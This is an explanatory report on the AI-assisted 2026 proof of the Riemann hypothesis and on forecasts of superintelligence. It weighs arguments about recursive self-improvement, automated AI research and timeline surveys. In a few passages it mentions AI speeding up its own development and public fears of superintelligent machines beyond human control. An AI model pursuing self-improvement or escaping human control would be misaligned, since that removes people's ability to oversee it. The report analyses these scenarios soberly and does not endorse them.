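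Confusion about the proof's length made it seem even more alien. Alpöge wrote that a version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and several outlets repeated the figure. Three days later he said the figure had been a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary.

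He was right about that. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions of the code, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000. The original had 17 million lines, more than 200 times as many as it needed, so a speaker who cites its length exaggerates how far the reasoning exceeds human understanding.

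Explaining the ideas has gone more slowly than shortening the code. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the central argument in 15 steps, with help from three AI systems. According to Root.cz, the proof connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, objects from other parts of number theory. It then constructs quantities that must be divisible by very high powers of a number, although a separate argument limits their size. Rubinstein's 265-page draft of 22 November left several intermediate results without a readable proof. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and neither has had a full independent review.

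On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still leaves out one essential estimate, a bound on an arithmetic quantity. So two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians could follow the outline of the proof but had to rely on the computer for some steps.

### What Alpöge contributed

Most of what we know about the division of labour comes from Alpöge. In passages reproduced by the newsletter thezvi, he says he set the direction. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. One of its suggestions was to study the primes up to X by chaining together about √X copies of a known construction, the theta lift, or about a thousand copies for primes up to a million.

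Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had just announced. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. According to Quanta Magazine, this one, unlike other recent AI results in mathematics, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, compared the person and the AI to a very skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

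The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI system can do together. To find out what the system could do without him, someone would have to give it an equally hard problem with a much less expert guide, or with none. This distinction matters a good deal when citing the proof as a sign that the threshold is near, because definitions of superintelligence concern the system alone.

### Wang's inference from the proof

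Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out his reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved some of the hardest problems in the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Wang argues that those problems demand more intellect than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. If the models still could not do that work, they must have lacked something other than intelligence, such as knowledge of the field, context or practical skill. Over the next two years, developers supplied much of what was missing, and AI became good at coding, cybersecurity and long tasks.

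Wang applies the same reasoning to research. He says the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as concluding that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence". He lists them as know-how in each field, "plumbing" and experimentation. He expects AI to vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field.

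His account of the past two years is somewhat persuasive. Sceptics who saw no wider significance in AI's competition mathematics results in 2024 would not have expected the progress in programming that followed. His praise is also somewhat more credible because the result is a competitor's.

The weak step in this argument is the assumption that all intellectual work lies on one scale, with proving the Riemann hypothesis near the top. That is a reasonable guess about people, because someone who can do advanced mathematics can usually learn to plan a project, but it is a poor guess about machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. More recently, a profile of GPT-5 by Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics and zero for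 storing long-term memories.

Wang also concedes more than he suggests in his list of what remains. Learning the know-how of an unfamiliar field is a cognitive task that people do when they change careers. A system that needs its developers to supply that know-how does not yet outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

### Solving problems and posing them

Other critics accept that the proof took great ability but doubt that it took the kind of creativity that builds new fields. Mathematicians invent concepts and also prove statements. Hindustan Times gives the example of a calculator, which could not have subtracted three from two before someone had invented negative numbers. The Algorithmic Bridge adds that solving the Riemann hypothesis does not make a system the equal of Riemann, who came up with the hypothesis.

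Before the proof, many mathematicians expected the problem to test this ability. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. The Algorithmic Bridge concludes that Claude does not seem to have invented entirely new mathematics. But the link between primes and theta functions that Root.cz describes may turn out to be a new connection of the kind Tao mentioned. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. At first glance, he thought the new proof used completely different ingredients.

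The objection about creativity therefore remains open, and mathematicians may settle it within months as they work through the shorter versions. Even if it holds, it weakens the case for superintelligence much more than the case for automated research, because a system that never posed a good question could still do an enormous amount of work on questions people gave it.

### Whether the skill carries over to other work

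Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, draws a narrower conclusion than Wang. In a post that thezvi quotes, he expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including making better AI. He also responds to the suspicion that companies advertise whichever famous problems happen to be easy for their AI. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis could not have been chosen afterwards for that reason, because people had already named it as a warning sign.

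Tests matter because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Mathematics in Lean suits this method almost perfectly because the marking is fast, takes little compute and is very hard to fool. Con-leche checked all of Alpöge's proof, about 1.5 million declarations, in just over three minutes on a large computer.

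Most other work gives much worse feedback. A wedding organiser learns how well the plan worked only once, months later, and the guests may disagree. A drug trial gives a clear answer but takes years. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

AI systems did poorly when they designed evaluations for METR and when they tried to answer the research questions of unpublished papers, which mostly supports this caution. But those studies were small, and they used systems that were public or soon would be, while Alpöge had an internal model.

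AI research is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than wedding planning. A program can measure whether a change to a model's training reduces its errors, which makes the work testable in Yudkowsky's sense. But the test may take weeks on thousands of expensive chips, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Someone also has to decide which of many possible experiments to run, and there is no quick way to judge that decision.

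### The feedback argument

If AI can do AI research, progress might speed itself up. I. J. Good's version of this argument starts with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Alexandr Wang's version, reported in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), requires a less capable machine. He expects AI to automate AI research soon because he considers it much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the popular version, in which AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it passes some threshold.

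Good's argument leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the last, which economists have measured in other fields. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Over about 20 doublings, that is roughly 15% more effort for each doubling than for the one before.

In a simple model where AI does all the research, progress accelerates on its own only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency also doubles the amount of research done per month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 times as long, and progress accelerates. If it needs 2.5 times as much work, it takes 1.25 times as long, and progress slows down.

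In the last row of the table, each doubling needs only 15% more work, as with chips, but half of the original research time goes to experiments that AI cannot speed up. The first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

| Assumption | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the work for each doubling | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 times the work | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
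| 2.5 times the work | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| 1.15 times the work, half of it slow experiments | 12 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

In the top row, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. No real process could do that, so some limit missing from the model would have to slow it down. In the bottom row, progress speeds up at first and then slows down, because faster thinking saves less and less time once experiments take up most of the time. For the first two or three doublings, an observer could easily mistake this progress for the start of an explosion.

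Experiments are one of the three gaps on Wang's list. If he is right that intelligence no longer limits AI research, computing power and time for experiments do, and more intelligence would help less than he expects. Believers in fast feedback reply that AI could design more informative experiments or learn what it needs from smaller models. That would reduce the slow half of the work, though nobody knows by how much. Progress also depends on how companies use their computing power. Wang says Mark Zuckerberg has called on all AI laboratories to use most of theirs to serve customers rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement.

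The best public evidence on whether feedback has begun is METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. That is close to the company's own threshold, and the confidence interval includes a full doubling. More computing power or staff could also explain some of the acceleration, and only the part that AI caused counts as feedback. Even a true doubling would be a single increase in speed, which is how both the top and bottom rows of the table begin.

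The industry as a whole shows less sign of acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, while AI came to write a large part of its developers' code. Ramez Naam argued in a September guest post on Smith's blog that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. His later finding that OpenAI's agents improved more slowly on real tasks than METR's trend would predict is consistent with that view. However, public indices cover models that companies have chosen to release or test openly, so feedback inside a laboratory would affect the indices only after a delay.

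Announcements about how much research AI performs are easy to misread, because that share can rise steeply long before research speeds up much. If AI took over a quarter of a project's work and finished it instantly, the other three quarters would take as long as before, and the project would run only 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project would run about 3.6 times as fast.

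### Arguments that an ingredient is missing

Yann LeCun has argued for years that systems trained mainly on text cannot reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He thinks a system needs an internal model of the physical world that it can use to predict the consequences of its actions and to plan. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.

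Later results have contradicted some of his earlier examples. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly larger language model would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. This refutes his prediction, though it does not show that chatbots understand tables as a child does.

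LeCun also argued mathematically that errors compound as a language model writes. If each word carries a small chance *e* of an irrecoverable error, the chance of completing *n* words correctly is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for a thousand words and about 0.005% for ten thousand. On this reasoning, a language model could never have produced a proof millions of lines long. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. A system that checks its work in Lean can find a faulty step and try again. LeCun's argument therefore applies mainly where mistakes go unnoticed until it is too late to fix them.

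Gary Marcus's best-known prediction, in its simplest form, has also held up poorly. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was hitting a wall, but capabilities have grown enormously since. His more specific argument was that neural networks would need to work together with software that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Claude with Lean is such a combination, so Marcus can fairly say that the proof supports his approach. But the proof doesn't support the claim that superintelligence is far away, because a superintelligent hybrid would count just as much as a purely neural one.

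His remaining argument is about reliability. A model can fail many times before it proves a great theorem, but an AI agent running a payroll has to succeed every month. The growth of time horizons at 80% success suggests that reliability is improving along with everything else, though a payroll needs a success rate much higher than 80%.

A third version of the argument is that AI systems don't learn from experience as people do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI agents could not yet do an employee's job, partly because nobody could expect them to remember what they were told. Patel had made a similar case that June by imagining a saxophone teacher who dismisses each student after one mistake and writes notes for the next. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. People become useful at work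 over months by noticing their own errors and learning how the workplace runs, while a language model starts each task much as it started the last.

In the October interview, Karpathy said that coding agents had been of little help with an unusual program he was writing. By January 2026, he reported that they were doing about 80% of his coding, up from about 20% two months earlier. His point about memory did not depend on his view of coding agents, and it has held up better than the other arguments in this group. It is also consistent with the score of zero for memory storage in GPT-5's profile.

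Developers usually try to substitute for learning by letting models keep notes and read very long documents. This helps a lot in programming, where most of the relevant information is in the files. It may also have been enough for the Riemann proof, or the model may have relied on Alpöge to remember what they had already tried. If notes can fully substitute for learning, AI systems already have the capability they seemed to lack. If not, they could keep setting records on self-contained problems for years without being able to replace a competent long-time employee.

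### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question whether capability is the right thing to measure. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the building of products, their adoption by individuals, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that let a technology transform an economy. These happen at different speeds. Factories, for example, gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around the new power source.

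"AI as Normal Technology" puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. The paper predicts that AI will transform society over decades, with people in control for most of that time. It argues that caution will limit how fast AI is adopted in dangerous settings, and it gives a good example. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital system. Failures like that reasonably make hospitals slow to trust the next program.

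The Riemann proof went through similar stages, some much faster than others. Checking the code took a day and shortening it took five, but two weeks later mathematicians were still working out the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether its rules allowed an award. These delays occurred even though mathematics has no patients or regulators and failure does almost no harm.

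Mathematics provides evidence against slow adoption. About half of all new mathematics papers now disclose contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher. In 2025, Scott Alexander, a blogger who works with the AI Futures Project, argued more broadly that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve.

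A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that an AI company using its own systems to speed up its research would bypass most of the delays they describe. A company that builds a research agent can use it the same day, on its own computers, without permission from a hospital or regulator. Their argument gives good reasons to expect superhuman systems to change the economy slowly, but weaker reasons to expect them to arrive late.

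In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with members of the opposing camp, the AI Futures Project, who expect very rapid progress. Both sides accepted that today's AI behaves like a normal technology, and that a sufficiently strong form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would not. They also agreed that systems could soon saturate most existing benchmarks and still fail at mundane tasks. They disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will arrive soon.

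### Observations that would separate the positions

A result from a field without an automatic checker would be more informative than another famous theorem, because everyone in these disputes now expects AI to be excellent at mathematics. For example, a system might answer an open question in history or experimental biology without an expert guide, and specialists might accept the answer without knowing where it came from. Wang's inference would look sound if systems began to do this regularly in fields for which their developers had not specially trained them. If mathematics and programming kept advancing for two more years while such work stayed poor, the proof would look more like an achievement confined to testable problems.

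The feedback argument can be tested by measuring how long successive improvements take while computing power and staff stay the same. The argument requires repeated speed-ups, so the fourth and fifth doublings would have to take less time than the third, as in the top row of the table, rather than more, as in the bottom row. Only the companies have the data, so outsiders would need the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR, but without the redactions.

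An employer could test the claim about learning from experience by having one copy of a system work in an office for six months, then comparing it with a fresh copy that has only the first copy's notes. If the experienced copy is no better, either the notes contain everything worth knowing or the system has learned nothing. Comparing both copies with an employee who started on the same day as the first copy would show which explanation is right.

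Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts long gaps between when AI can do a job and when organisations depend on it, especially where mistakes are costly. Short gaps in hospitals or courts would be strong evidence against this view, but long gaps there would not show that superintelligence is distant, because AI companies could be automating their own research in the meantime.

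## Forecasts of the date, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Some of those observations will take years, but people who have to plan want a date now. Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### The current forecasts

AI Impacts, which ran the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), has asked AI researchers many of the same questions four times since 2016. The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The date was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

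AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers it surveyed answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 existed. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

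The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts more often, polling computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. It compares their forecasts with those of the public and of "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting world events (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under FRI's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio.

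The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, and its dates have moved a lot within a year. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon such a system would need from three years to one. By August, the group preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolate, because this method did not depend on his guess about the time horizon (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their dates became only slightly earlier.

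The group made a much bigger change to its forecast on 10 November because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

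That is a large revision to base on one uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 the feedback would be much weaker than the new forecast implies. Other forecasters had thought a dramatic acceleration unlikely. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that the field would make six years' worth of progress in two years at some point in the next few years, and superforecasters gave 8%. That would take a threefold speed-up across the field. A doubling at one company falls short of that, but it makes the superforecasters' 8% look low.

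Forecasts of superintelligence itself are rare. The AI Futures Project's computer model had a median date of mid-2030. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems choose which experiments to run, a skill that AI researchers call taste. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts, and the AI systems' scores had been doubling every three months since December 2025. Replacing one input in the model with this growth rate moved the median date to late 2028. The paper calls the substitution naive because its tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much of the research at a leading laboratory.

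Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about superintelligence. About 6% thought it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25 years. The sample is too small to support many conclusions about the field, but opinions varied widely even though everyone answered the same question.

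In late July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Metaculus defines each by a list of tests. For the second, the AI must pass for a human in a two-hour conversation, and a robot must assemble a model car, among other tests.

| Forecaster | Who answered, and when | Event | Condition | Date |
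|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None | 50% chance by 2098 |
| FRI | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, by a demanding definition | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
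| FRI | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | Its own forecasters, November 2026 | AI can replace all human researchers at an AI company | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 volunteers, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 volunteers, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | None | October 2032 |

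All of these forecasts predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has since raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Bettors on one prediction market reacted more strongly. Within about a week, they raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous mathematics problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. The newsletter thezvi called this an overreaction, but also considered 5% too low.

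### Why the dates cannot be compared directly

The seven forecasts in the table cover more than one event. A delay in robotics could push back Metaculus's second date even if AI outperformed people at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and the FRI experts' date of 2050 could both be right if AI took over research at AI companies and then needed decades to match top professionals in every other office job. The AI Futures Project would consider that very unlikely, but this disagreement is about what happens after 2027 and is not apparent from the two dates alone.

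Conditions are easier to overlook than definitions. Take the FRI experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and their median of 2050 if it does arrive by then. The chance of AGI by 2050 is:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" is misleading, because the estimated chance of AGI by then is 40%. The unconditional median is the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%, which is later than 2050. If the other 40 percentage points were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the chance would grow by 0.8 points a year and reach 50% in about 2062. If more of them fell soon after 2050, the median would be in the 2050s. These dates are approximate because both inputs are group medians, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.

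The AI Futures Project's condition has the same effect. Suppose someone accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Their overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%, which makes it less likely than not.

A survey date can also hide disagreement. In AI Impacts' survey, each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If half the researchers thought there was a 90% chance of reaching the milestone by 2042 and the other half thought there was a 10% chance, averaging would give 50%, a figure nobody had given.

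The wording of the question affects the forecast even more. AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. In the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years. This is strange, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, and both questions concern what machines could do, regardless of whether employers adopt them.

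AI Impacts does not know the reason for the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents considered several particular jobs before answering the question about all occupations, and this may have reminded them how much each job involves. Some may also have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Anyone who quotes 2042 without 2098 is reporting only the earlier of two answers from the same people.

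Smaller changes in how the question is asked also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The second version tends to produce later dates.

People who report surveys can introduce further errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes AI Impacts' milestone as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. It is a much lower threshold than AI Impacts' actual milestone, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to the older survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, gave an even chance of reaching the lower threshold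 around 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence within 30 years after that.

FRI corrected a mistake of this kind in its own report, which had presented one result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030. An expert could predict that split in opinion without thinking that rapid progress had a 23% chance.

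### Predictions that came too early

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Even on the most generous reading of today's evidence, that forecast was more than four decades too early.

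In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. Forecasters may favor a date about 20 years away because it is soon enough to be interesting but far enough off that people will have forgotten who made the prediction by the time they can check it.

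The 2042 date from AI Impacts was 18 years away when the researchers answered the survey, which closely fits the pattern of AI always being predicted about 20 years away. But under that pattern, the predicted date would get later as time passed, and in AI Impacts' surveys it got 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Forecasters now also have years of measurements to extrapolate from, which Simon lacked. His failure is a good reason to distrust confident intuition about the date, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a trend that METR and Epoch AI have measured separately.

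Company leaders' forecasts have continued to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The four misses were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fifth prediction, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, came true. Because the site picks the most prominent predictions, its 20% success rate does not apply to forecasts in general. It also grades a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that is completely wrong.

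In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, they used more data and raised this estimate to about 75%.

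The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 49 months, until about May 2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months, until about November 2028. Both estimates assume that the percentage stays constant. According to the grading, slower growth in computing power and staff could cause further delay.

*AI 2027* treats 2027 as the most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but puts the year by which it has an even chance of arriving later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. If 2027 has a 20% chance and each later year has less, 2027 is the most likely single year, but superintelligence will still probably come later. It would therefore be a misreading to call the forecast a failure just because superintelligence does not arrive in 2027.

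The grade also depends on what one measures. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later. The largest AI company was also earning more in September 2026 than the scenario had forecast. But Naam argues that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, AI agents are far behind the scenario and falling further behind. The people who graded the scenario also wrote it, which is another reason to take Naam's comparison seriously.

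### Predictions that came too late

Over the past two years, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

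Benjamin Todd, a member of FRI's panel, included his own errors. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but the best system scored 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

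Todd attributes part of his error to assuming a pace between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since. He also expected scores to rise linearly rather than exponentially. A small rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling. If the score keeps doubling at the same rate, it will later go from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, whereas a linear forecast would put it at 12%.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the December 2024 survey, the median was about 2054, according to Todd. The same researchers gave an even chance of machines surpassing people at every task by 2042, 12 years before their date for the mathematics problem. The two forecasts are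 hard to reconcile, and the researchers may not have compared them.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof came less than two years after the second survey. A strict judge could say that AI has not yet solved one alone, because Levent Alpöge guided the work, but few people who said 2054 can have expected even this much by 2026. In 2025, a quarter of FRI's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

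The Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also far too late. According to thezvi, it was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and had reached only 2035 just before the announcement. Many people on the site do not keep their predictions up to date, so they probably expected a proof a little earlier, though not close to 2026. The mathematician Daniel Litt lost an even-odds bet that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, though his side had looked very safe at the time.

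Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and there has not been one. But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected. They thought the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July.

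The recent errors mostly concern tests with clear answers and quick marking, where AI has improved fastest, so they don't justify moving every forecast earlier. Nobody knows whether forecasts of AI that can do every cognitive task are also too late, because such AI doesn't exist yet and a forecast that it will arrive in 2042 can't be scored in 2026.

### What a communicator can say

A speaker can say that the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The speaker can fairly add that the group follows the evidence closely, has generally expected faster progress than occurred, and based the latest change to its forecast largely on METR's estimate of progress at one company, Anthropic.

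For AI that matches or outperforms people across cognitive work, the wider surveys point to the 2040s and 2050s. FRI's experts also see a one-in-five chance that AGI, as FRI defines it, will not arrive this century. A speaker who cites AI Impacts' figure of 2042 should say that it actually dates from December 2024 and also give the accompanying figure of 2098. The speaker should also mention that many experts of the same kinds have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics and programming.

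There is no good survey on superintelligence itself. A speaker who offers "2028 to 2030" should say that the range comes from a single model and that changing one input moved its forecast by 19 months. In a short interview, this may be enough: "One group that tracks this closely thinks AI could be doing its own research next year. Larger groups of experts expect AI that outperforms top professionals around the middle of the century, and lately they have been surprised by how fast AI is improving."

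## What the public already believes about how close it is

People who hear such a forecast already have some idea of how close superintelligence is. Surveys of these beliefs produce conflicting results, and much of the conflict comes from how pollsters ask the question.

### When people expect it

The earliest public estimates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the US nonprofit Sentience Institute. In 2023 the institute asked a nationally representative sample of US adults when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would first exist. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others. Metaculus's forecast that December put AGI nine years away, and researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a much later date of 2047.

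The institute did not define any of the three terms because it wanted to record what people took them to mean. The median respondent expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although most definitions treat the two as roughly the same. The median date for AGI passed in 2025, and whether that prediction came true depends on what respondents meant by the term.

A Swedish survey produced almost the opposite result. *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey that invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 took part between June and October 2024. It asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28.4% said yes, and they tended to put it more than 20 years away, whereas the median American expected AGI in two years. The two countries may really differ, but the Swedish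 question also set a demanding threshold that included physical work, while the Americans could interpret AGI as they chose.

More of the Swedes, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that match people at every job. At least one respondent in 20 must therefore have expected the first but not the second. Those answers are consistent if the person imagines a superintelligence that can't do manual work such as plumbing. It seems more likely that many people reacted to each phrase separately, and that films had shown them runaway machines but not the office software that comes before them. A speaker can't assume that listeners have a sequence of thresholds in mind.

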